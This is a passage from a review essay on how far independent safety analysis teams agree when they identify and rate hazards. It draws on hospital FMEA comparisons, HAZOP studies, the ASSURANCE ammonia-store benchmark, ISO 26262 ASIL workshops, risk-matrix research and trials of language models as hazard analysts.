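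The two groups agreed much more on some parts of the process than on others. For the blood test itself, each group listed five risks, and four of them matched fully. For scheduling appointments, one group listed five risks and the other thirteen, and none matched fully. A blood test has few steps, whereas scheduling problems can be described in many ways.

Two of the researchers first matched the lists independently, with only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then added the category of partial matches and settled their differences by discussion. Counting each partial match as half a match, they estimated that 190 risks might exist in total.

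Even 190 leaves out some important hazards. Earlier investigations of the service had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, yet it was almost absent from both lists. The task diagram covered only work under the service's control, so neither group had much reason to look further. The FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it did not fit the structure of the analysis. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood. Capture-recapture cannot estimate hazards like these, because a hazard excluded by the shared starting point has almost no chance of appearing on either list, however closely the lists agree.

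### Chemical plants

In Finland, Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), had separate analysts study the same industrial systems in parallel. Suokas used three measures that are still helpful for telling repeatability and completeness apart:

- Repeatability is the number of hazards that one team found, divided by the number that anyone in the experiment found.
- Coverage is the number that a method found, divided by all the known hazards of the kind that the method is meant to find.
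- Validity is the number of hazards in accident reports that the method also found, divided by all the hazards in those reports.

The first measure overstates teams' performance because it ignores hazards that nobody found. By that measure, the defence companies scored 87% and 89% at the end of their contest, and the two hospital antibiotic teams scored about 60%.

According to Caseley and colleagues, teams using HAZOP reached 100% repeatability for hazards in only one of Suokas's three experiments. Repeatability fell to as low as 50% when Suokas also counted the deviations that could lead to an accident and the permanent features that made one more likely. HAZOP's coverage was 89% and its validity 71%. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas attributed many omissions to the way HAZOP guides the search, which is closer to a set of hints than an algorithm.

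Some causes are much harder to think of than others. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a databank. They judged that four common methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified 55% of the contributing factors if someone had applied them to the whole plant. The figure was 66% for physical factors, 49% for human factors and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the process were especially difficult to identify. The percentages are rough because they rest on the investigators' opinions about analyses that nobody carried out. The pattern is still good evidence that some hazards are harder to find than others, and it suggests that two HAZOP teams may well overlook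 the same management failures.

Companies with several similar plants can compare different teams' findings without setting up an experiment. Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, examined HAZOPs of two processes, each run at several sites. They found that a hazard was just as likely to be on only one site's list as on every site's list. Their reasons why studies of nominally identical plants differ include different versions of the method and different views of how likely or serious an event would be.

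When only one site lists a hazard, the others have not necessarily missed it, because supposedly identical plants are seldom identical. Rushton and colleagues warn that even small or subtle differences between installations can matter. A team may also have considered the hazard, judged the existing safeguards good enough and left it off the list, since some companies record only what calls for action. Even so, the finding casts doubt on a practice that Rushton and colleagues encountered offshore, where companies tended to study one of a set of similar installations and treat that as sufficient. They would miss both the local differences and whatever another team would have noticed. Comparing the lists afterwards takes little effort, and Downes, in *The Benefits of Comparing Similar Hazards across 'Sister' Plants*, reports that the chemical company FMC gained substantially from doing this,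 starting with its hydrogen peroxide plants around the world.

### Language models as a second team

If a second human team is too expensive, a computer might produce another list of hazards cheaply. Engineers have been trying to automate HAZOP since the 1980s, at first with hand-written rules and models of how a disturbance spreads through a plant. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, report that people judged only about 10 to 30% of the scenarios from one such system to be correct and useful. Others claimed much better results for their own systems, but nobody had organised a trial of several systems on the same plant.

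In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same plant diagram and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. The text similarity scores were above 86%, but only 19 to 37% of the scenarios were valid, which shows that a worksheet can closely resemble an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. Two of the four were GPT-4o and its smaller version, which were well behind the best models by the time the study appeared, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current models can do.

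It is also unclear how well a second group of experts would have scored. Lee and colleagues used one expert worksheet as their reference, and the hospital teams each found only about a third of what the other found. To the extent that "valid" meant agreeing with that worksheet, a competent human team might have lost marks too. In a fairer test, at least two human teams and the model would analyse the same plant separately, and researchers would check whether the model differs from the humans more than the humans differ from each other.

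Other comparisons use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In this method, analysts describe a system as controllers that issue commands, then ask when it would be dangerous to give a command, omit it, mistime it or stop it too soon. Each answer is an "unsafe control action". *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports that human reviewers rated 39 of 50 unsafe control actions from a model as correct and useful, six as correct but useless, and five as incorrect. After an engineer reviewed the control actions and added to them, the model wrote 50 accident scenarios, of which the reviewers approved 49. The example came from the STPA handbook, so the model may have seen it in training. The ratings also don't measure how many hazards the model missed.

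*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) addresses omissions by comparing ChatGPT's results with human analyses of two systems. When the researchers used ChatGPT only once, it produced unsafe control actions that the humans had not listed, but missed some that they had. With repeated exchanges between expert and model, the combined list contained everything the humans had listed and more. The most productive arrangement also took the most time and required the most skill from the expert. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, studied collaborative manufacturing and found that a structured workflow with a language model took experts less effort than a traditional workshop. However, the results were less complete than those of experts working alone.

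Models may also differ from people in how they rate the risks. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models and a group of senior and specialist professionals rated cybersecurity scenarios. The models' ratings broadly followed the same pattern as the experts' but were lower on average. The researchers call this underestimation, which assumes the experts were right.

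Models also differ from each other, and comparing their lists raises the matching problem again. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, ran an STPA tool with models from five companies and obtained between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Their original program for comparing two analyses reported total disagreement if the models had given the same controller different names. A second version matched entries that shared enough words. Software that compares the meaning of sentences instead gave a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most kinds of entry. The researchers regard the higher figure as an upper limit, since sentences with similar meanings can still describe different hazards. The analyses were the same under each method, so a published agreement rate for two hazard lists is of little use without the rule for counting a match.

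A model's list is most useful as a check if the human team makes its own list before seeing it. Two teams that start from the same model's draft will probably list more of the same hazards, because both will keep much of the draft. The capture-recapture formula would then give a lower estimate of the total, even if neither team had found anything new.

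## Different teams calculating the risk of the same plant

Teams that agree an accident is possible can still disagree about how often it will happen and how far the harm will reach. In the European ASSURANCE project (1998–2001), seven teams calculated the risk of the same ammonia store so that researchers could measure this disagreement.

The teams came from a consultancy, a regulator, a university and four research institutes, in six countries. Two more institutes compared the results. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes what they found. The plant was an ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser factory. It had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, several pipelines, and places to unload ships and trucks. Ammonia is poisonous, and a large leak can drift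 into nearby streets as a cloud.

All seven teams had the same documents. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the teams also spent two days at the site, then sent in questions, and adopted common assumptions where questions remained open. The owners wanted the plant to stay anonymous, so the organisers invented its surroundings and weather. They also placed more people near it than lived there, because very low risks would have exaggerated the spread between the teams' results.

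All the teams identified the most important accidents, but they described them differently. *ASSURANCE* (Hourtolou, 2002), an account by a member of the French team, reports that one team used "probable" for frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million a year, which another team called very improbable. The teams then agreed on eleven accidents that everyone would assess. Six teams calculated frequencies, while the French team counted how many independent failures each accident would require.

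The table gives the lowest and highest frequencies per year for five of the eleven accidents (10⁻⁶ a year means once in a million years). The last column comes from a second round, in which the teams repeated the calculation with some shared assumptions.

| Accident | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest | Same ratio, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch feed pipe leaks badly | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 42 | 26 |
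| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 620 |
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 6 |
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 3,100 |

The teams' estimates for the 10-inch pipe ranged from once in 50 million years to once in 2,500 years. The table's lowest figure for the ship unloading arm may be a mistake. That team assumed six cargoes a year and a failure rate of 6.8 in a million per cargo, which gives 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, ten times the published figure. Even with that correction, the highest estimate for the arm would be 580 times the lowest.

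### Why the estimates for one pipe differed so much

Most of the teams used roughly the same formula for the 10-inch pipe:

frequency of rupture = length × failure rate per metre per year × fraction of the year in use

The team with the lowest estimate considered 100 metres of pipe, in use for 20 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Another team considered 900 metres, in use all the time, and chose a failure rate twice as high:

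100 × 10⁻⁷ × 20/8,760 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸

900 × (2 × 10⁻⁷) × 1 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁴

The second result is about 8,000 times the first. The length accounts for a factor of 9, the failure rate for a factor of 2, and the hours of use for a factor of 438. Engineers usually argue about failure rates, which come from generic data (published figures that pool the records of many plants), but the choice of rate had little effect here. Most of the difference came from the hours of use, which the plant's operators could have provided.

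The highest estimate came from a team that considered only 10 metres of pipe. That team added the chance that something would strike the pipe from outside, which dominated its estimate.

Lauridsen and colleagues accept that some of the spread came from the exercise itself. In a real study the analysts would have more contact with the plant's staff. The French team's accident definitions also specified the point where a pipe broke, which left the other teams to decide how much pipe to count. For the second round, everyone assumed 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year, and the highest estimate fell to about six times the lowest.

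The teams nearly agreed this time, but they were using shared values that the organisers had chosen to make the teams comparable, and those values may not match the real pipe. The pipe connects the refrigerated tank to the ship terminal, about 900 metres away. Two of the teams had originally believed that it was hardly ever used.

Shared assumptions helped less with other accidents. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically a factor of 10 to 100, with the truck unloading arm as the exception. In their figures, however, the ratio is above 100 for four of the eleven accidents, all involving ships or trucks. Hourtolou also found the largest differences for mobile equipment. Analysts can fairly easily look up the rate of pipe ruptures in a table, but the rate of truck unloading accidents depends on what the driver and operator do.

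For example, one team divided the failure of the truck unloading arm into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Generic data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and these guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the team's estimate exceptionally pessimistic and note that the range of the six estimates would be much narrower without it. It might still be the best of the six, because a truck can drive off while connected, and a figure for mechanical rupture alone leaves that out.

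The spread for the truck's own tank grew in the second round because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold. The analysts had agreed on some inputs but evidently changed others.

Hourtolou concluded that expert judgement was the largest source of variation. The group had hoped to separate the effects of judgement from those of the models by giving every model the same inputs, but could not because the models required different information. Some needed only the length and diameter of a pipe, while others also needed the number of valves or the cause of the leak.

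### Agreement about which accidents are most likely

The teams agreed more closely on the ranking of the accidents than on their frequencies. Four of the six ranked the ship unloading arm accident as the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues report that all the teams ranked a rupture of the truck's tank as the least likely, although one team's first-round frequency for the 10-inch pipe was lower.

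A company can use such a ranking to choose which accident to work on first, even if every frequency is wrong. Deciding whether the plant is safe enough requires comparing a frequency with a limit, so the ranking is not sufficient for that. The teams may also have agreed on the ranking partly because they shared sources. Three of them, for instance, used the same failure rate for the 10-inch pipe.

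The French team's method gave close to the opposite order. The team counted independent failures, which put the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship unloading arm among the least likely. A simple count treats a safeguard that fails once in ten demands the same as one that fails once in ten thousand, so Lauridsen and colleagues argue that it cannot describe the risk unless someone also judges how good each safeguard is.

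### What the spread did to land-use decisions

Planners use these calculations to decide how close to a plant people may live. Some countries, including France at the time, based the boundary on the distance at which an accident could kill. Others, including the Netherlands, based it on the yearly probability that an accident would kill someone living at a given spot.

Under the French approach, the worst accident that all six of the other teams had analysed was the rupture of a pressurised tank. Their estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill 1% of people in unfavourable weather ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. Under the Dutch approach, the limit for an existing plant was a one in 100,000 chance of death a year. Five teams produced comparable maps of the zone where the risk exceeded this limit. Its average radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, so the largest zone covered about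 110 times the area of the smallest. For new plants, where the limit was one in a million, the radii were closer together, from 820 to 1,676 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues observe that the choice of analyst could matter more to the planner than the choice between the two approaches.

Some of the disagreement about distances came from gaps in knowledge. If a ship's tank ruptures, part of the ammonia dissolves in the water and the rest evaporates. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8 to 60%, and their estimates of the lethal distance in a moderate wind ranged from 185 to 3,100 metres. Some of the disagreement came from different interpretations of "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank. Some teams assumed that the whole contents escaped at once, others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one assumed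 a hole in 40% of the roof.

Dutch planners also limited how many people a single accident could kill. At a frequency of one in 100,000 a year, the limit was ten deaths. The teams' figures ranged from 20 to 2,000, so they all agreed that the plant was unacceptable. That agreement depended on the size of the invented population. With a tenth as many people nearby, the same calculations would give roughly 2 to 200 deaths, and the teams would have disagreed about whether the plant was acceptable.

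### Earlier and later benchmarks

ASSURANCE followed a similar European exercise in which eleven teams took part between 1988 and 1990. That exercise also covered an ammonia store, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. Markert and colleagues report that the teams' final results differed very widely and that nobody could trace the causes in enough detail. The ASSURANCE organisers therefore compared their teams' work after each stage.

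The Joint Research Centre had also run four exercises on parts of a risk assessment, covering system reliability, common-cause failures, human error, and sequences of events. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) brings them together. In the second exercise, ten teams analysed the emergency water supply of the Grohnde nuclear reactor in Germany. The organisers hoped the series would eventually lead to agreed procedures (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987).

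The most worrying result from this period is that, in an early exercise in system reliability, the error ranges the teams gave around their own estimates were significantly narrower than the spread between those estimates. Lauridsen and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by Aniello Amendola for this result.

If two teams' ranges do not overlap, at least one range must exclude the true value. Some of the teams were therefore overconfident, which was visible only because several teams had analysed the same plant. A regulator who received only one analysis would see a careful estimate with a modest error range, and would have no reason to suspect that another competent team would have put the figure far higher or lower.

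Analysts had even more freedom in a later exercise, in which nine partners each used their usual methods to assess an imaginary hydrogen refuelling station surrounded by houses, a school and shops. *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods* reports a wide range of results and conclusions, and the organisers again found it difficult to say which assumptions were responsible. They then held a second phase with a smaller, fixed set of accidents and, much like the ASSURANCE teams, came to understand better how modelling assumptions affect the conclusions.

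In *Benchmark risk analysis models*, Ale, Golbach and colleagues (2002) compared the risks that Dutch analysts calculated for an imaginary plant with five combinations of method and software. They asked the analysts to follow the "coloured books", Dutch guidelines with standard accidents, frequencies and models. The results lay largely within a factor of ten of each other, which Ale and colleagues describe as a tremendous improvement on earlier benchmarks.

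The comparison with ASSURANCE is not entirely fair, because the Dutch participants worked with tools available in one country and on a plant designed to include common types of accident. The Dutch results themselves are better evidence that the books helped, because the participants differed little on events the books covered and more where the method was less well established.

Even so, every participant departed from the books somewhere, because the software required it, for convenience, or on principle. Ale and colleagues did not expect the authorities to notice such departures in practice. They thought further improvement would be difficult unless the law required teams to follow the books.

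### The same method applied to fuel tanks

British fuel companies used the same method, layer of protection analysis, for the overfill studies they sent to the regulator after the Buncefield explosion. Most also used the same limit of one in a million a year. Their conclusions look consistent. Analysts recommended a SIL 2 safeguard in eleven of the fifteen studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed, SIL 1 in one, and no new SIL-rated safeguard in three.

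The calculations behind those conclusions were far less consistent. In one study, the frequencies of the events that could start an overfill added up to 0.00024 a year, and in another they added up to 11.8 a year. The sites and fuels differed, and the second site received many more deliveries (192 a year, against 14), but even per delivery the second figure is more than 3,000 times the first. In the first study, the analysts multiplied several small probabilities of human error together as if the errors were independent. In the second, the analysts estimated the errors for that particular site. The two groups of analysts also drew the line between a starting event and a safeguard in different places, so the totals do not measure quite the same thing.

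Chambers and colleagues also calculated, from each study's own results, how reliable an extra safeguard would have to be to meet the company's limit. For the eleven studies that recommended SIL 2, the answers fall into these bands:

| Safeguard needed, by the study's own figures | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Less than SIL 1 | 4 |
| SIL 1 | 4 |
| SIL 2 | 2 |
| SIL 3 | 1 |

Only two of the eleven recommendations match the calculations. The analysts may have settled on SIL 2 for other reasons, such as caution or the regulator's known preference for SIL-rated automatic shut-offs. In the study whose calculations required SIL 3, the company first proposed improvements with no SIL rating, then decided on SIL 2. Chambers and colleagues approve of the tendency to recommend more protection, given how many faults they found in the studies. But anyone who saw only the recommendations would think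 the calculations had given similar results.

The industry and regulators responded with detailed guidance in December 2009, and the companies submitted new studies based on it. *A discussion of some common pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes what the regulator's reviewers found in them. Many problems were familiar, including unsuitable data, safeguards that were not independent and poor treatment of human error. Some analysts had taken ignition probabilities from a report on classifying hazardous locations, but the data were for blowouts on offshore platforms. One engineer did not know where the company's error probabilities came from, only that the company had always used them. None of the studies listed a human factors specialist among the people involved. Chambers and Pearson set out to discuss problems and did not count how common each one was, so the guidance may have improved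 the studies in other ways.

### Whether regulators should prescribe the method

Regulators have good reason to tell analysts which method and figures to use. Without a rule, two towns beside identical plants could have very different areas closed to housing because their councils hired different consultants. A company could also look for the consultant who gives the lowest risk estimate. If a prescribed figure is wrong, every analysis at least contains the same error, and the regulator can correct it in one place.

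The objection to prescribed figures is that they can remove the disagreement between teams without removing the uncertainty. If the rule book gives one rupture rate for all pipes, every team will report that rate, whether or not anyone knows the true one. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, note that the results of analysts working independently can differ by orders of magnitude, and that it is virtually impossible to validate estimates of rare, severe accidents by experiment. Prescribed figures therefore suppress one of the few available warnings that an estimate is uncertain.

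Whether a rule makes estimates more accurate depends on how wrong it is. Suppose each team's error has two independent parts, one that all teams share because they use the same rule book and one of its own. Measure both on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means a factor of ten. If n teams average their results, the typical error is

√(shared² + own²/n)

Suppose that teams working without a rule book share no error, but each is typically wrong by a factor of ten, which is an error of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. A rule book reduces each team's own error to 0.2 but introduces a shared error of 0.7, a factor of five. The typical total error of a single team then falls from 1 to 0.73, but that of the average of six teams rises from 0.41 to 0.70. The six teams would also agree so closely that nobody would suspect an error of that size.

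These numbers are invented, but they show why the dispute is hard to settle. Most companies pay for only one analysis, which is a reason to use the rule book if its figures are closer to the truth than a typical analyst's. For rare accidents, few people can tell whether this is true.

A regulator can define "catastrophic rupture", say how much of a pipe to include, and require analysts to take the hours of use from the plant's records. These rules are much safer to prescribe than others because they remove disagreement that has nothing to do with how pipes fail. Such disagreement accounted for most of the gap between the two calculations for the 10-inch pipe. Lauridsen and colleagues recommend defining the accidents very precisely and reporting every assumption so that the authorities can check it, but concede that complete reporting is difficult.

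Agreeing on a rule is also a political problem. When the European guidance on safety reports came up for revision, some member states opposed more detailed recommendations because they already had their own. The Joint Research Centre's *Guidance on the Preparation of a Safety Report* describes serious concerns that the guidance might adopt practices that conflicted with those of some countries.

A regulator that prescribes a rupture rate could still pay a few teams to estimate it independently every few years. Companies would have one figure to work with, and the regulator would know how much the experts disagreed.

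## Experiments on rating and presenting hazards

When two complete analyses disagree, it is hard to tell which step caused the disagreement, but an experiment can isolate one step. Researchers can give people a hazard to rate instead of asking them to find it first. They can also give two groups the same information in different forms and compare the answers.

### How three ratings become an ASIL

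Under the international standard ISO 26262, car companies rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure is how often a car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, from E1 (less than once a year for most drivers) to E4 (on almost every drive), with E0 for situations considered extremely unlikely. Controllability is the share of people who could avoid the harm, which is at least 99% for C1, at least 90% for C2 and less than 90% for C3.

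A table in the standard, which Khastgir and colleagues reproduce, converts these ratings into an ASIL. For classes 1 and above, it amounts to adding the three class numbers:

| Sum of the classes | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D (most stringent) |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM (ordinary quality management) |

Suppose one analyst rates a steering failure S3, E4 and C3. The sum is 10, so the steering needs ASIL D. A second analyst thinks the victims would probably survive (S2), the dangerous situation arises monthly (E3) and nine drivers in ten would cope (C2). The sum is 7, which gives ASIL A. The analysts differ by only one class on each scale, but their ratings lead to the most and least stringent of the four levels.

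The analysts may agree even more closely than their classes suggest. If one thinks 91% of drivers would cope and another thinks 89%, the first must choose C2 and the second C3.

### Twelve specialists and a driverless pod

Khastgir and colleagues ran a workshop in 2017 or shortly before to see how consistently specialists use the scales. The twelve participants came from North America and Europe, and eight had taken part in international committee discussions of ISO 26262. They worked in three groups of four and rated two events involving a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In one, the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes when it should not.

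Each group rated both events in four 25-minute rounds. The organisers mixed the groups after the first and third rounds. After the second, they handed out rules for rating severity and controllability.

| Round | Rules | Pod hits someone | Pod brakes by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
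| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, all three groups rated the collision S3, so the gap between QM and ASIL C came entirely from their exposure and controllability ratings. The organisers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but the exposure ratings for the collision varied more than the severity or controllability ratings.

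The severity rules replaced judgement with a table. For example, if the pod is travelling at more than 16 km/h, hitting a pedestrian moving at less than 2 km/h counts as S2, and hitting one moving a little faster counts as S3. The controllability rules used the pod's speed and braking power, the distance to the obstacle and the time before impact.

The rules did not have the effect the organisers hoped for. In round 3, with the same people in each group as before, two groups changed their severity rating for the collision to S2 while the third chose S3, so the groups agreed less than they had without the rules. Controllability ratings for both events also varied more.

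In the last round, all three groups arrived at ASIL A, but they disagreed about the ratings behind it. Two groups rated the severity S1 and the third rated it S2, so the third must have given a lower rating for exposure or controllability to reach the same level.

Khastgir and colleagues nevertheless see signs that rules can reduce variation. The workshop is weak evidence, since it had only three groups and two events, and no group worked through all four rounds without the rules. Practice and swapping members between groups could also have brought the ratings closer. On the other hand, specialists might agree more about an ordinary car than about a pod with no steering wheel, because the standard's definition of controllability assumes that someone is driving.

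Some of the trouble came from the rules, which people also had to interpret. The organisers had shortened them for the workshop, leaving out details such as whether a collision was head-on or from the side, and the groups filled these gaps with different assumptions. Two groups thought the rules made the process more objective, but the third objected that the rules were open to interpretation.

After the workshop, Khastgir and colleagues revised the rules in response to the experts, who had asked for the type of collision and more context. The organisers also planned to add exposure rules, worked examples and a longer introduction. They left testing the revised rules to later workshops, so their 2017 results do not show whether the revision made the ratings more consistent.

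The organisers had told participants not to question whether the rules were valid, and some of the rules look odd. For example, a pod with good brakes that is less than 6 metres from an obstacle and less than a second from impact counts as harder to control at under 11 km/h than at 11 to 16 km/h. Groups that followed this rule carefully would agree on a doubtful rating.

A company could also avoid inconsistent ratings by rating each function only once. Somasundaram and Vijayakumar (2026), in *Unique Methodology to Cluster and Reuse the "Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment"*, warn that engineers who analyse the same function in several systems may give it inconsistent risk levels, or even set conflicting safety goals. For example, engineers have for years separately analysed three power steering designs, one electric and two partly hydraulic, that do the same job. Somasundaram and Vijayakumar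 propose a single analysis that later projects can reuse. This should save work and make the risk levels consistent, but every system would share any error in the analysis, as with a prescribed failure rate.

### Why multiplying scores misleads

Shebl and colleagues explain why multiplying the three FMEA scores is unsound. The scores are ordinal, so only their order has meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

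Consider two failures with the same product:

| Severity | Probability | Detection | Product | Product if severity is one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 |

One extra point of severity adds the product of the other two scores, which is 64 in the first case and 24 in the second. Two teams that agree on those two scores but differ by one point on severity can therefore end up with quite different priorities, depending on how high the two scores are.

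Very different failures can also get the same product. There are 24 ways to reach 60, including a failure with the worst possible severity that hardly ever happens (10 × 1 × 6) and a harmless failure that happens constantly (1 × 10 × 6). Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible products. The two highest are 1,000 and 900, so a difference of 100 points at the top of the scale may reflect a one-point difference in one score.

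The deeper problem is that a team could renumber an ordinal scale without changing its meaning, and this could change which failure gets attention first. Suppose one failure scores 9 × 2 × 5 = 90 and another scores 4 × 5 × 5 = 100, so the second gets priority. If a severity of 9 means a death and 4 means a day in bed, the team could just as well write 1,000 in place of 9. The harms would stay in the same order, but the first failure would now score 10,000 and come far ahead.

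Adding scores can be sound if each step on a scale multiplies the real quantity by a fixed factor, because the scores then act as logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) explains that teams who add category numbers assume steps of about a factor of ten, while those who multiply them assume roughly equal steps. The ASIL table, which amounts to addition, fits the first assumption fairly well for controllability, where up to 1% of people fail to avoid harm in C1 and up to 10% in C2. The assumption is harder to defend for severity, where the factor depends on a value judgement about how many moderate injuries are as bad as one death.

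### Risk matrices

Risk matrices assign a rating to each combination of frequency and severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Many of the other pairs get the same rating even when their risks are very different.

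A simple matrix might have two categories on each axis, divided at a 50% chance and a loss of £500,000. A hazard below both limits is low, one above both is high, and the others are medium. A 1% chance of losing £10,000 and a 49% chance of losing £490,000 are both low, although the expected loss is £100 for the first and about £240,000 for the second.

The matrix can also put two hazards in the wrong order:

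| Hazard | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | £150,000 | £90,000 | Medium |
| B | 40% | £350,000 | £140,000 | Low |

These two hazards lie on the line where the probability plus the loss in millions of pounds equals 0.75. Every hazard on that line rated medium has a smaller expected loss than every one rated low. A manager who used the matrix to choose between a medium hazard and a low one on the line would always be wrong, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time. This is what Cox means by calling matrices "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated.

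The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that such correlations are quite common, because organisations often face a mixture of frequent small problems and rare large ones. A fuel depot with weekly drips and a remote chance of an explosion is one example. The problem also occurs in real matrices. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a US military standard that ranks fuel leaks in the wrong order.

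Organisations also disagree about how to rate the cells. Jensen and colleagues describe a survey by Kaya, Ward and Clarkson, who asked English hospitals for their matrices. Of the 100 that replied, 99 used five rows and five columns and multiplied the row number by the column number. But the hospitals divided the scores into coloured bands differently, which produced 28 different matrices. The same score could be in the top band at one hospital and a lower band at another.

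### Placing the same hazard in different cells

The matrix would have these problems even if everyone agreed about the hazard, but in practice people disagree. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, gave students photographs of three public places with unprotected edges, where someone could fall to their death, and asked them to rate the risk on a five-by-five matrix. The ratings varied greatly, even after the students had taken time to reflect and learn. Ball and Watt attributed much of this variation to differences in people's beliefs and views of the world.

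The students had only basic instruction in using a matrix. Kosovac, Davidson and Malano (2019), in *Are We Objective?*, tested people who use matrices at work. They gave 77 professionals from four Melbourne water authorities short descriptions of seven fictional projects, and asked them to score each one with their own authority's procedure. The score is likelihood times consequence, each up to 5, so the maximum is 25. Four of the projects were:

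| Project | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a pipe along a busy road | 1 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Build a pump station | 1 | 20 | 10.0 |
| Recycle water for drinking | 2 | 25 | 13.7 |
| Stop adding fluoride to the water | 1 | 25 | 10.2 |

Each of the seven projects received ratings from low to extreme. Unfamiliar projects, such as recycling water for drinking, tended to score higher than routine ones, but scores varied widely for both. Scores also varied widely within each authority, so differences between the authorities' procedures do not explain the disagreement.

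Multiplying likelihood by consequence makes some of this spread look worse than it is. If one person rates both as 2 and another rates both as 4, their scores are 4 (low) and 16 (high), even though every rating is only one step from 3. But scores of 1 and 20 for the same pipe would require a much larger disagreement.

In *How subjective is technical risk assessment?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, the safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan discuss the study's weaknesses. The project descriptions were only a couple of paragraphs long, so participants had to make many assumptions. They also had to give each whole project a single score, so one person might have been thinking about traffic hitting the workers and another about the excavation. Rae also has doubts about the statistics, and some of the calculated ranges do extend to 29 on a scale that stops at 25. But he defends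 the choice of participants, who were not risk specialists but were the sort of people the authorities had designed the procedure for.

The two defence contractors, who had spent hundreds of hours on the work, agreed much more closely about severity. The water study therefore probably exaggerates how much careful teams would disagree, but it is still a reasonable test of what happens when an organisation asks one busy manager for a number.

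### Whether the exact cell matters

People who defend risk matrices often argue that their main use is to organise a discussion. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings, but finds matrices very effective for getting timely results from a facilitated workshop. The consultancy Risktec, in *The Matrix Reloaded*, holds that a hazard's exact cell should not be too critical, and that a company should use a more detailed method if a decision depends on it.

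This is a good defence of some uses, in which the discussion and the record may be worth more than the rating. A team that argues about whether a fall would kill someone may discover that one member knows about a handrail and another does not. Jensen and colleagues also describe teams that use a matrix to record how each proposed safeguard would change the risk, so that others can check it.

The defence fails when an organisation bases decisions on a hazard's cell in the matrix. Kosovac and colleagues explain that risk ratings help determine which water projects get funding. In the car industry, the ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test a system. Several writers cited by Jensen and colleagues advise against using the matrix to decide whether a risk is tolerable, partly because the raters may not know what a remedy would cost.

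It is also unclear whether a matrix is the best way to start the discussion. Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells risk software, argues that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping accident scenarios and checking that the critical safeguards work. Rae and Provan suggest, slightly facetiously, a matrix with two cells, one for risks that need more work and one for risks that do not. Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions. Researchers could test this by giving some teams a matrix and others only a list of scenarios, then comparing the safeguards they choose.

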